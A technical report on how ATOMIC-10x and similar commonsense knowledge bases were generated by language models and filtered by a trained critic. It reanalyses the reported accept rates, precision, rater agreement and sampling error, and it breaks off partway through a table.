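# Critic models and language-model judges as checks on machine-generated commonsense knowledge

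## Commonsense knowledge bases and the move to machine-written entries

A commonsense knowledge base is a large collection of short statements about everyday life, stored in a fixed format so that programs can look them up or learn from them. Typical entries state that a person pays after buying groceries, or that a person is larger than a dog. Both examples come from *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022), which adopts an older description of common sense as "millions of basic facts and understanding possessed by most people". For a long time, human experts and online contributors supplied the statements. More recently, a language model (a program trained to predict text) has written the entries of some very large collections, and a second model has decided which to keep.

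Most entries of this kind have exceptions. The statement about groceries holds even though some shoppers steal, because it only claims to describe what is typical. Such a claim is harder to check than a date or a capital city, for which one good source is enough. The line between commonsense and reference knowledge is not sharp, however. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) surveys the definitions in use and concludes that almost all earlier work treats the two as one thing. It argues for separating them because people write down reference facts, such as laws, far more often and more consistently than common sense.

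### The if-then triple

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format most relevant to this report. Each entry is a triple of an event, a relation and an inference. X and Y stand for people, and each relation has a short code that starts with "x" if the inference is about X and "o" if it is about someone else.

| Event | Relation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| X makes Y's coffee | xNeed (what X had to do first) | put the coffee in the filter |
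| X pays Y a compliment | oWant (what others want afterwards) | to compliment X back |
| X calls the police | xAttr (how X comes across) | lawful |
| X adopts a cat | HinderedBy (what could prevent it) | X is allergic to cats |

The first three are from ATOMIC. The one about the cat is from its enlarged successor, ATOMIC-2020, which Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) described in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*.

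One event can have many correct inferences. Before drinking coffee, X may have brewed it or bought it, and both entries belong in the collection. A knowledge base like this therefore has no answer key. A new triple may be correct even if it matches nothing already in the collection, so a person or a program has to evaluate it.

### What ordinary text leaves out

Everyday facts are hard to mine from the web because people seldom state them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with counts from about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" appeared 2.84 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. They also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world, which extracted the claim that people have eyes about 935,000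 times and the claim that people have a spleen 1,568 times.

Gordon and Van Durme's explanation begins with the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Speakers therefore leave out what the listener already knows, and what they do say leans towards the unusual and the interesting. Counting repetitions does not correct this bias. In an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims that Gordon and Van Durme cite, claims found at least twice got better ratings than claims found once, but further repetition made almost no difference. They did see ways around the problem, such as using what speakers reveal without meaning to. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs.

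Mining can produce a knowledge base of poor quality. Hwang and colleagues had crowd workers rate 3,000 random entries from each of several knowledge bases. The workers accepted only 41.7% of the sample from TransOMCS, a collection of 18.48 million entries converted automatically from parsed web sentences. They accepted 88.5% of the sample from ATOMIC, which was written by crowd workers.

### Writing ATOMIC-2020 by hand

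Sap and colleagues gathered about 24,000 common events from stories, books, web word counts and a list of idioms, then showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each event, a form asked questions such as whether X typically needs to do anything beforehand, and if so what. Up to three workers saw each event for each relation, and each could give up to four answers. They answered in free text because a long menu of categories would have taken time to learn and limited what they could express. Pay was above $12 an hour. The workers wrote 877,000 triples in nine relations, and other workers who checked a sample judged 86.2% of the answers valid.

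Hwang and colleagues expanded those triples to 1.33 million, in 23 relations that also cover physical objects and sequences of events. They paid workers about $15 an hour. To collect hindrances, they reworded each event as a wish, so that "X adopts a cat" became "X wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers why it might not happen. This produced more than 100,000 entries, with reasons such as allergies, landlords and a lack of pet shops. About 130,000 more entries describe uses of objects, including deliberately odd ones, such as using a popcorn bucket as a hat. The team also selected 172,000 entries from ConceptNet, an older and partly crowdsourced collection, after removing dictionary relations and simple geographic facts.

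In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) compared seven of the 23 relations with a machine-written alternative. They estimated that the 608,936 human-written triples in those seven relations cost about $40,000, or about 6.6 cents each. They call the estimate conservative but do not show how they calculated it. At $12 to $15 an hour, it would pay for 16 to 20 seconds of work per triple, which is believable for typing a few words but leaves little time to check them. The number of triples is also uncertain, since Hwang and colleagues' table adds up to about 788,000 for the same seven relations. Duplicates or a held-back test portion might explain the difference. With the larger count, the cost would be about five cents per triple.

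### Prompting a model instead

West and colleagues built the machine-written alternative, ATOMIC-10x, by giving GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, a few human-written examples and an unfinished one to complete. This produced 6,456,300 triples for about $6,000, or about a tenth of a cent each. ATOMIC-10x has more than ten times as many entries as the human-written knowledge base and cost less than a sixth as much.

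The gap is so wide that the uncertainty in the estimates hardly matters. For instance, it is unclear whether the $6,000 includes the 10,000 human ratings the team used to train its filter. But the team paid raters 17 cents a task, so those ratings cost at most $1,700.

Text omits the obvious, so it was unclear why a model that learned from text should be able to write commonsense entries. In 2020 the evidence was mixed. Hwang and colleagues asked models to complete unfinished triples and had people rate the results. Raters accepted 36.6% of the completions from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and 73.0% of those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They accepted 84.5% from a much smaller model that had trained on ATOMIC-2020. Raters judged only 1.3% of GPT-2 XL's hindrances plausible.

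Larger language models do seem to handle some of what people leave unsaid better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colour of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate the reporting bias in their training text. Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of this bias, those that depend on which words appear near each other. The result covers only colours, and the wider question is still open. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies reporting bias in models that combine images and text, and describes the commonsense version of the problem as one that large hand-built collections overcame by supplying what text lacked. That remedy becomes partly circular if a model trained on text now writes the collections.

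The method has spread to encyclopedic knowledge. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) extracted 38.4 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a smaller companion model for $6,992. Each entry cost about a fifth of what West and colleagues paid. Hu and colleagues advise against treating the result as a gold standard and call it an approximation of the model's factual beliefs.

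When machines write entries cheaply, checking them becomes the main expense. At 17 cents per rating task, and assuming five triples per task as in Hwang and colleagues' evaluation, having three people rate every entry in ATOMIC-10x would have cost about $660,000, over a hundred times what the entries cost to produce. So people rate a sample, and a model checks the rest.

### The vocabulary of checking

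The generator is the language model that writes the candidate triples; in ATOMIC-10x it is GPT-3. A critic is a classifier trained on human accept-or-reject labels. It scores every candidate so that the builders can discard those below a cutoff. A good critic gives a low score to "X cannot find his shirt / as a result / X is wearing a shirt". A judge does a similar job without that training, as a general language model prompted for a verdict. In *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates the factual plausibility of model-generated commonsense statements. The human panel is the group of paid raters who vote on whether an entry is acceptable, typically three per entry with the majority deciding.

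Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts entries. Precision is the share of the entries it keeps that are good, and recall is the share of all the good entries that it keeps. For example, if 800 of 1,000 triples are good and a critic keeps 700, of which 665 are good, its precision is 665/700, or 95%, and its recall is 665/800, or 83%. A builder can nearly always raise precision by keeping only the safest entries, but this lowers recall.

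Both numbers depend on what counts as "good", and the standard varies. West and colleagues rely on human ratings. Hwang and colleagues also report "coverage precision" and "coverage recall", which compare one knowledge base with another. ATOMIC-2020 has a coverage precision of 9.3% against ConceptNet, which is the share of its triples that also occur in ConceptNet, and a coverage recall of 47.8%, which is the share of ConceptNet's triples that it contains. The low precision is not evidence that the remaining triples are bad, because most of them deal with things that ConceptNet leaves out.

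Human raters disagree, and some of their agreement is luck. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for panels of several raters, takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same verdict, averaged over the entries. Chance agreement is what they would reach by voting at random in the same overall proportions, calculated by squaring the share of each verdict and adding the squares. If raters accept nine entries in ten, chance alone produces 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement. Observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is why West and colleagues can report 90.5% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.41, which by a common convention counts as moderate. Kappa measures only consistency, so raters who share a mistaken belief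 will still score very well.

### Three figures called accuracy

Papers in this field use "accuracy" freely, and the word can cover at least three quantities.

The critic's test score measures how well its verdicts match human labels held out of its training. West and colleagues report a score of 94.0 for their best critic, using a measure that averages precision over all possible cutoffs. This score evaluates only the critic, so a knowledge base full of bad entries could still have a critic with an excellent score.

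A judge's accept rate is the share of sampled entries that a prompted language model approves. Hu and colleagues report that a model with web search labelled 92.8% of a sample of 1,000 of their triples true. They also report a human figure of 94.5%, from a sample of 200. With so few human ratings, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the two rates are compatible, but this does not show that the person and the model would have marked the same entries false.

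Commonsense papers usually use "accuracy" to mean the share of entries that a human panel accepts. In Hwang and colleagues' "Accuracy" table, the 91.3% for ATOMIC-2020 is the share of sampled triples that most raters called true at least sometimes.

The figures 94.0, 92.8 and 91.3 measure three different things, and they differ in how they would respond if the models were wrong about the world. Air travel is a useful example. In Gordon and Van Durme's data, web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although a motorcycle is several hundred times likelier to crash per mile travelled. A generator that has absorbed this slant might repeatedly write that X boards a plane and, as a result, X's plane crashes. A judge trained on much the same text may share the slant, in which case its accept rate would not change. The panel's accept rate would fall if the raters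 knew better, which they probably do about flying but may not about less familiar subjects. The critic's test score could stay the same if the critic had learned to reject such entries from raters who rejected them, or if the critic and raters were both wrong in the same way.

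## How ATOMIC-10x was generated and filtered

Every triple in ATOMIC-10x starts with an event, so West and colleagues had GPT-3 generate the events first. They chose 100 events from ATOMIC-2020 as examples, leaving out events that had grammatical or logical errors or were too similar to each other. For each request, they put ten of these, chosen at random, in a numbered list and left item 11 blank for GPT-3 to complete. One list includes "PersonX looks at flowers", "PersonX never gets angry" and "PersonX unloads an atomic bomb".

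Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, generated the text for ATOMIC-10x. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The team used nucleus sampling, which limited Davinci to the most probable continuations that together make up 90% of the total probability. They also penalized repetition.

Davinci produced 165,000 different events. West and colleagues compare this with 6,200 events in the human-written knowledge base, but that number is probably too low. Sap and colleagues started from about 24,000 events. West and colleagues also list 109,000 "unique tokens" for the human-written events, which seems to mean the total number of words. Dividing that by their average of 5.2 words per event gives about 21,000 events, and the same calculation gives the correct 165,000 for Davinci. The machine-written list is therefore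 about eight times as long as the human-written one, rather than the 27 times implied by the 6,200 figure.

### From events to triples

Each of the seven relations had its own prompt, with a short instruction, ten human-written examples and an unfinished one. West and colleagues found that numbering the examples made GPT-3 follow the pattern more closely. Phrasing that implied the relation also helped. For example, one version of the prompt for things X had to do beforehand puts "Prerequisites: For this to happen, X needed" before "to wear running shoes". Ordinary first names such as Devin and Jean worked better than X and Y, so the team used names in the prompts and put the letters back afterwards.

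The researchers asked for ten inferences for each event and relation. With 165,000 events and seven relations, that came to about 11.6 million requests, too many to afford with Davinci, so they used Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3. ATOMIC-10x therefore comes from two models, and the weaker one did the task that involves more reasoning, connecting events with their causes and effects.

The team then deleted duplicates and fragments of fewer than three characters, which left 6.46 million triples. This step removed 44% of Curie's output before any critic was applied, leaving an average of 5.6 of the ten inferences for each event and relation. Deleting duplicates also affects the accept rate, because a triple counts once even if Curie generated it several times. If Curie repeated correct inferences more often than wrong ones, the knowledge base looks less accurate than Curie's raw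 output would have.

Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample of these triples, compared with 86.8% of a sample from ATOMIC-2020. West and colleagues trained a critic to find the roughly one in five machine-written triples that were bad or not clearly good.

### Training the critic

The team randomly chose 10,000 triples from ATOMIC-10x to train and test the critic. One person rated each triple, instead of the usual three, and a triple that the rater found too unfamiliar to judge counted as not accepted. The team trained the critic on 8,000 of the labeled triples, used another 1,000 as a validation set to choose between versions of the critic, and kept the last 1,000 for a test.

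The critic is a version of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that researchers mostly use to classify text. West and colleagues added a small network that turns RoBERTa's internal representation of a triple into a score, then adjusted all the parameters to fit the labels. The best results came from a copy of RoBERTa that had already trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had marked by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This probably helped because a model that has learned to spot contradictions can more easily learn to recognize bad triples like the one in which X cannot find his shirt but is wearing it.

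The team tuned the critic to maximise "R@80%", which normally means recall at 80% precision. This is an odd target, because 79.3% of the validation triples were already good. A critic could reach 80% precision by discarding nine bad triples out of 1,000 and keeping everything else, so a mediocre critic would score almost as well as an excellent one. The critic turned out well anyway, but a stricter target might have produced a better one.

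West and colleagues also tested whether they needed human labels. GPT-3 can assign a probability to any text, so they tried discarding the triples to which it gave the lowest probability. They scored each triple by the probability of the whole text and, separately, by an average per word fragment, which avoids penalising longer entries. Both methods filtered much worse than the trained critic.

There are two likely reasons. First, nucleus sampling had already removed the most improbable continuations, so the remaining triples were all fairly probable under GPT-3. Second, a sentence's probability depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is true. For example, "X is happy" is a likely continuation of almost any event, including many that would make X miserable. Eight thousand human judgments gave the critic information that was missing from GPT-3's probabilities, or at least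 was not in a form this simple method could use.

### The product-of-experts formula

West and colleagues describe the combination of GPT-3 and the critic with a formula:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x|p) · A(x)

Here x is a candidate triple, p is the prompt, and P_L(x|p) is the probability that GPT-3 writes x in response to p. The L stands for "loose teacher", the paper's name for GPT-3 without a critic. A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products of the two terms are rescaled to add up to 1. The general technique is called a product of experts, and a zero from any one of the models rules out an output.

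Suppose GPT-3 had only three ways to complete "X goes jogging / X needed". It writes "to put on shoes" half the time, "to get up early" 30% of the time and "to be asleep" 20% of the time. The critic accepts the first two and rejects the last. Multiplying each probability by 1 if the answer is accepted and 0 if it is rejected gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Dividing these by their sum, 0.8, gives new probabilities of 62.5%, 37.5% and 0, which keeps the two accepted answers in the same five-to-three ratio.

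Nobody can carry out this calculation, because GPT-3 can write an enormous number of different texts. But A(x) is 1 for triples that the critic scores above the builder's cutoff and 0 for the rest, so the builder can sample from the new distribution simply by letting GPT-3 write as usual and deleting every triple below the cutoff.

A critic therefore cannot correct a triple that is nearly right or supply a fact that GPT-3 never wrote. The formula also describes the finished knowledge base only roughly. In the jogging example, GPT-3 would write about five copies of one answer for every three of the other, but removing duplicates leaves one copy of each.

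### Awkward wording and faulty logic

West and colleagues describe two kinds of triple that the critic filtered out. In some, the event and the inference do not fit together, as in "X was kidnapped / as a result / X feels safe". In others, the event or the inference is bad by itself, as with the event "PersonX appears to be three-dimensional", for which it is hard to think of any sensible inference.

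To find out how much of the critic's success came from each kind, the team compared it with versions that could use only part of the triple. They scored each version by average precision, the measure on which the critic scored 94.0. To calculate it, one ranks the triples from highest score to lowest, notes at each good triple what share of the list so far is good, and averages these shares. If the ranking goes good, bad, good, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 83%. Random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the share of good triples in the whole set.

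| What the critic could use | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random scores) | 79.3 |
| The inference only | 81.9 |
| The event only | 86.2 |
| Both, without any interaction between them | 87.1 |
| The whole triple | 94.0 |

The fourth row comes from EMAP, a method that approximates the full critic as closely as possible using only the sum of a score for the event and a score for the inference. "X was kidnapped" is a reasonable event and "X feels safe" is a reasonable inference, so the sum of their scores would be high. Only the full critic can take into account that the two clash.

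The full critic improves on random scores by 14.7 points. Scoring the two halves separately accounts for 7.8 of those points, and the interaction between them for the other 6.9. West and colleagues attribute the first gain to detecting awkward phrasing and the second to detecting faulty logic.

The labels do not fit perfectly, though. One of the paper's examples of awkward phrasing, "PersonX has a fire in the bath", is grammatical but describes something strange. The experiment actually separates faults in one half of the triple from faults in how the halves combine. Its results also do not show how many triples were deleted, since a point of average precision does not correspond to a fixed number of them.

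The result for events is the most useful one for someone building a knowledge base. A critic that sees only the event achieves 6.9 of the 7.8 points available without interaction, even though it cannot tell a good inference from a bad one about the same event. Each of Davinci's events appears in about 39 triples on average, so one bad event can lead to dozens of bad triples. Checking the 165,000 events before generating inferences with Curie might have removed many of these triples at a fraction of the cost.

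These scores come from the validation set, which the team also used to choose the best critic, so the 94.0 may be slightly too high. However, West and colleagues report that the critic still performed well on the test set.

### What each cutoff keeps

The accept rates below come from West and colleagues' human panel. Only one version of the paper lists the intermediate cutoff at 3.6 million triples. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

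| Triples kept | Share kept | Accept rate | True-pass rate (t) | False-pass rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no critic) | 100% | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.1 million | 79% | 88.4% | 89% | 43% |
| 4.4 million | 68% | 91.5% | 79% | 27% |
| 3.6 million | 56% | 94.3% | 67% | 15% |
| 3.0 million | 46% | 95.3% | 56% | 10% |
| 2.5 million | 38% | 96.4% | 47% | 6% |

The true-pass rate, t, is the critic's recall, meaning the share of good triples (those the panel accepted) that it lets through. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of bad triples that it lets through. The paper does not report either rate, but both can be calculated from the published share of triples kept and the published accept rates before and after filtering.

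Take the strictest cutoff. The critic keeps 38% of the triples, and 96.4% of those are good, so the good triples it keeps make up 0.38 × 0.964 = 36.6% of the original collection. Good triples made up 78.5% of the original. Therefore:

t = (0.38 × 0.964) / 0.785 = 47%

The same reasoning for bad triples, which are 3.6% of those kept and 21.5% of the original, gives:

f = (0.38 × 0.036) / 0.215 = 6%

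At this cutoff the critic removes 94% of the bad triples, but also more than half of the good ones. It deletes about 1.3 million bad triples and 2.7 million good ones, so a panel rating the discarded triples would accept about two thirds of them.

The mildest cutoff keeps about 90% of the good triples but also lets through over 40% of the bad ones. The resulting version has an accept rate of 88.4%, already higher than ATOMIC-2020's 86.8%. Light filtering was enough to reach this rate because most of Curie's triples were good to begin with.

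Each further step deletes a larger share of good triples. About 41% of the triples removed in going from 6.5 to 5.1 million are good, compared with about 69% from 5.1 to 4.4 million and about 90% in the last step, from 3.0 to 2.5 million. By this estimate, the last step deleted half a million triples that were at least as good as the human-written ones to raise the accept rate by 1.1 points. The 90% is sensitive to small errors in the two accept rates, so it could easily be off by several points.

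The accept rate is the critic's precision, so the table can also be used to check the critic's validation score. Averaging the accept rate over all values of t gives between 93.7 and 95.4, depending on how accurate the highest-scoring triples are. This agrees well with the 94.0 from the ablation, even though the two calculations use different human ratings.

Discarding good triples is not necessarily a mistake, because GPT-3 could write more at about a tenth of a cent each. The 2.7 million good triples lost at the strictest cutoff cost about $2,500 to generate. At the human price of 6.6 cents each, the same number would have cost about $178,000. The more serious worry is that the critic drops triples according to its scores, so true statements that resemble the ones raters rejected are the most likely to go. Generating more triples would not bring those back.

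The right cutoff also depends on what the knowledge base is for. *CAR* (2023), a paper on commonsense question answering, reports only marginal gains from ATOMIC-10x even at high cutoffs.

### The same filter on other sources

The accuracy of a filtered knowledge base depends on the generator as well as the critic. A little algebra turns the definitions of t and f into a rule about odds, where the odds are the number of good triples for each bad one:

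odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (t / f)

Before filtering, 78.5% of Curie's triples were good, which is odds of 3.65. At the strictest cutoff, t/f is about 7.3, which raises the odds to 26.8, or 96.4% good. If the same critic, with the same t and f, filtered the output of a weaker generator that was right 65% of the time, the odds would rise from 1.86 to 13.6, for an accept rate of 93%. That rate would be more than three points lower solely because the generator was weaker.

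In a small experiment along these lines, West and colleagues took triples from GPT-3 Curie, two freely available language models (GPT-J and T5-11B), and the human-written ATOMIC-2020. For each source they collected 2,000 ratings and trained a separate critic on 1,400 of them. The table gives the percentage of triples that raters accepted, depending on how much of the source the critic kept.

| Share kept | ATOMIC-2020 (human) | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-J | T5-11B |
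|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.0 | 79.3 | 71.7 | 64.7 |
| 80% | 87.9 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 70.8 |
| 60% | 88.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 79.4 |
| 40% | 91.7 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| 20% | 90.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

Without filtering, the sources' accept rates differ by up to 19 points. When the critics keep 40%, the gap is under four points. West and colleagues conclude that a cheaper model plus heavy filtering could produce a knowledge base of similar quality, which seems right if quality is measured by accept rate.

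According to the paper, only GPT-3 continues to improve towards 100% under extreme filtering, while the other sources level off at about 90%. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than the percentages suggest. If the test sets had 300 triples each, as the paper's split implies, keeping 20% leaves 60, and the difference between 98.3% and 90.0% is 59 accepted triples against 54.

The paper's main claim, that machine-written knowledge can exceed human-written knowledge in quality, rests on comparing filtered ATOMIC-10x (96.4%) with unfiltered ATOMIC-2020 (86.8%). When both sources go through a critic, they are equal in quality at 60% and at 40% of their original size. This comparison is not conclusive, because these small critics are weaker than the main one, which reached 96.4% while keeping about 40% of the triples. But it suggests that most of ATOMIC-10x's lead in quality comes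 from the filter rather than from GPT-3. GPT-3 has a clearer advantage in volume, since ATOMIC-10x still has four times as many triples as people wrote after 62% of it is removed.

### Filtering and diversity

A strict critic might keep only safe and repetitive entries. To check for this, West and colleagues compared each inference with the others for the same event and relation using BLEU, a score based on shared words and two-word sequences. They counted inferences that scored 0.5 or more as too similar and removed them one by one until all those remaining scored below 0.5. The number remaining is the size of the diverse part of the knowledge base.

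The diverse part shrank from 4.38 million triples without a critic to 2.00 million at the strictest cutoff, but its share of the whole rose from 68% to 80%. West and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs further study. They suggest that GPT-3 tends to reuse a few common sentence structures when it writes something inconsistent. A critic could learn to recognise those structures, and removing the triples that use them would improve both accuracy and diversity.

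A simpler explanation is possible, because deleting triples at random would also raise the share of diverse ones. Suppose Curie wrote three inferences for an event and two are near-copies, so two of the three, or 67%, count as diverse. Deleting one at random has a two-in-three chance of removing a near-copy, which leaves only diverse inferences. Otherwise it removes the odd one out, and half of what remains is diverse. The average share after deletion is 83%, even though the deletion did not depend on wording or truth.

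The same thing can happen at the scale of ATOMIC-10x, where the strictest cutoff reduces the average group from 5.6 inferences to about 2.2. Keeping a random 38% of the triples would raise the diverse share from 68% to about 88% if all the near-copies came in pairs, or to about 79% if they came in clusters of five. The observed 80% falls within that range, so the critic may not have removed repetitive entries any more often than others. A comparison with a random sample of the same size would show whether it did, but the paper does not report one.

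The measure also misses repetition across different events. If a filter left only "X feels happy" beside every event, each inference would be the only one in its group, and the result would count as 100% diverse. West and colleagues list only about 2,000 distinct inferences for how X feels in ATOMIC-10x, spread over 1.03 million triples, so the same few feelings recur across hundreds of events. The human-written knowledge base has 12,000 distinct inferences for this relation in 62,000 triples. The prompt may partly explain the repetition, since nine of its ten example answers for this relation are a single adjective. For several other relations, such as what X wants or needs, ATOMIC-10x has at least twice as many distinct inferences as the human-written knowledge base.

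## What the human accuracy figures measure

The 96.4% accept rate for the strictest version of ATOMIC-10x is based on human ratings. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each sampled triple, and the majority decided. The workers saw the triple in plain words, without GPT-3's probability or the critic's score, so the critic determined which triples stayed in the knowledge base but not how the workers rated them.

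This independence makes the figure better evidence than a model's verdict would be. The wording of the form and the people who filled it in determine what the figure measures.

### What the form counts as accepted

The form asked how often each triple holds true and offered five answers. West and colleagues then reduced the answers to three outcomes.

| Answer | Explanation on the form | Outcome |
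|---|---|---|
| Always/often | Always or quite often true | Accepted |
| Sometimes/likely | Sometimes true, true for some people, or likely | Accepted |
| Farfetched/never | False, farfetched or unlikely | Rejected |
| Invalid | Makes no sense | Rejected |
| Too unfamiliar to judge | The worker cannot evaluate it fairly | No judgement |

One triple on the form reads "PersonX fails to go home / as a result / PersonX is grounded". This happens to some teenagers and hardly any adults, so "sometimes" is a sensible answer, and the triple then counts as much as one that always holds. The accept rate therefore measures plausibility. A rate of 96.4% means that most raters could imagine the inference following from the event often enough to accept it, not that it usually follows. The paper does not give separate rates for the top two answers, so readers cannot tell how many accepted triples describe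 what normally happens.

The second and third answers also overlap. In the earlier example, X boards a plane and, as a result, the plane crashes. A careful worker could call this acceptable because it is sometimes true, or farfetched because it is unlikely. Whether the panel would catch a generator that writes about plane crashes too often therefore depends partly on how its members read the scale, even if they all know that flying is safe.

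The workers had little time to think about such cases. West and colleagues estimated that rating a set of five triples takes 30 seconds at most, or about six seconds per triple. That is enough time to notice that a kidnapped person would not feel safe, but not to look anything up. Workers were not required to look things up either, and could choose "too unfamiliar" on the form if they did not know the answer off the top of their heads.

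Workers could also tick a box if a statement was true but outdated, and another if it was prejudiced or offensive. The example of prejudice in the instructions is the claim that homeless people are lazy. Neither box affects the accept rate, so a triple would still count as accepted if two workers chose "sometimes" and also ticked "prejudiced".

### Sampling error

The panel rated 3,000 triples from unfiltered ATOMIC-10x and 1,000 from the human-written ATOMIC-2020. West and colleagues chose 3,000 so that at least 1,000 would remain after the strictest filtering. Since the critic keeps 38% of the triples at that cutoff, the 96.4% accuracy figure was measured on about 1,140 of them.

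The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p in a sample of n is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the strictest cutoff this gives:

1.96 × √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,140) = 1.1 percentage points

The table shows the same calculation for the other versions. The sample sizes after filtering are estimates based on the share of triples the critic kept.

| Version | Triples rated | Accept rate | Difference from ATOMIC-2020 |
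|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-2020 | 1,000 | 86.8% ± 2.1 | |
| ATOMIC-10x, no critic | 3,000 | 78.5% ± 1.5 | −8.3 ± 2.6 |
| 5.1 million triples | 2,370 | 88.4% ± 1.3 | +1.6 ± 2.5 |
| 4.4 million | 2,040 | 91.5% ± 1.2 | +4.7 ± 2.4 |
| 3.0 million | 1,380 | 95.3% ± 1.1 | +8.5 ± 2.4 |
| 2.5 million | 1,140 | 96.4% ± 1.1 | +9.6 ± 2.4 |

The most strictly filtered version's lead over the human-written entries is about four times its margin of error, so chance cannot explain it, but the mildest version's lead could easily be luck. The data support the claim that a moderately filtered ATOMIC-10x gets better ratings than the human-written entries, but they don't show that discarding the worst fifth is enough to achieve this.

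These margins are calculated as if every triple were an independent draw. If a few busy workers did most of the rating, their rating habits would affect hundreds of triples and the true margins would be wider. They would have to be much wider to cover a gap of nearly ten points.

How unfamiliar triples are counted also affects the comparison slightly. West and colleagues put 1.9% of the human-written sample and 0.8% of the strictly filtered one in the "no judgement" column, and count those triples as not accepted. Excluding them raises the two accept rates to 88.5% and 97.3% and narrows the gap from 9.6 points to 8.8.

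Any serious doubt about the comparison must therefore be about systematic error, which a larger sample would not reduce. The panel might err in the same direction on many triples, or apply standards that favour one of the two collections.

### How often three raters disagreed

West and colleagues do not define their 90.5% agreement figure. If it means the share of rater pairs that gave the same verdict, it is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.41. Raters accepted roughly 80% of the triples in the combined sample, so chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and 90.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

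The numbers do fit if 90.5% is the average share of raters who sided with the majority. In a unanimous vote, all three raters side with the majority, and in a two-to-one vote, two of the three do. An average of 90.5% means that about 28.5% of the votes were split. A split vote contains one agreeing pair out of three, so the share of agreeing pairs is:

1 − (2/3 × 0.285) = 81%

Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.41, which matches the published value. If this reconstruction is right, more than a quarter of the verdicts were decided by a single vote.

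Split votes mean different things depending on why the raters disagreed. Suppose every triple has a correct answer and each rater makes mistakes independently at the same rate. To produce 28.5% split votes, each rater would have to be wrong about 11% of the time. The majority of three would be wrong only about 3% of the time, because at least two raters would have to be wrong about the same triple. Such a panel would accept only about 97% of the triples in a flawless knowledge base. The published 96.4% would then be close to the highest score expected, and many of the rejected triples would be correct.

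That is the most favorable interpretation for ATOMIC-10x, and probably too favorable, because some of the disagreement must come from triples that have no clear answer on this scale, such as the one about the plane crash. A larger panel would measure more precisely how people divide on those triples, but it would not settle them.

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of disagreement directly in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. They took their method from a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, in which "noise" means variation between judgements that ought to be identical. One part, level noise, is variation in how strict people are overall. If three raters see the same 100 triples and accept 70, 80 and 90 of them, level noise is the standard deviation of those three rates, or about 8 points. Another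 part, pattern noise, comes from disagreement over particular entries, as when one rater is lenient about feelings but strict about physical effects.

Kejriwal and colleagues measure pattern noise by calculating how much raters differ on each entry and then taking the standard deviation of those differences across entries. The result is zero when raters agree on every entry, as they intended, but it is also zero when every entry divides the raters equally, which would make the labels close to worthless.

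Their main finding does not depend on that formula. They collected several labels per entry in a laboratory and on Mechanical Turk, where workers marked 2,000 short statements such as "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible. Both settings produced considerable noise, which changed estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.

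Such a shift is as large as ATOMIC-10x's lead over the human-written entries. But level noise can only create a gap between two collections if different people rate them, or if the same people change their standards in between. West and colleagues appear to have used the same pool of workers and the same form for both collections, so unusually strict workers would have lowered both rates. Level noise is more likely to distort comparisons between accept rates from different rounds of rating. The accept rate for GPT-3's inferences was 78.5% in an earlier round and 73.3% in a later one. West and colleagues attribute the drop to variation in the raters and to a different set of events.

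Noise affects the critic more directly. It learned from triples that only one person had rated, so the label of a borderline triple depended on whether a strict or a lenient worker rated it. At a slip rate of 11%, about 850 of the 8,000 training labels would be wrong. A classifier can tolerate many such random mistakes because they are not all in the same direction.

### Thirty triples from each source

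The small experiment with four sources also relied on single ratings. When the critics filtered most heavily, keeping a tenth of the triples, GPT-3's accept rate reached 100%. West and colleagues took this as support for GPT-3 as a source of high-quality knowledge.

Each source has 300 test triples, so a tenth is 30. Every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of triples out of 300, which makes the counts recoverable. The next table shows how many triples the raters accepted in each successive group of 30, starting with those the critic scored highest.

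| Source | Best 30 | Next 30 | Next 30 | Next 30 | Total out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-2020 (human) | 27 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 110 |
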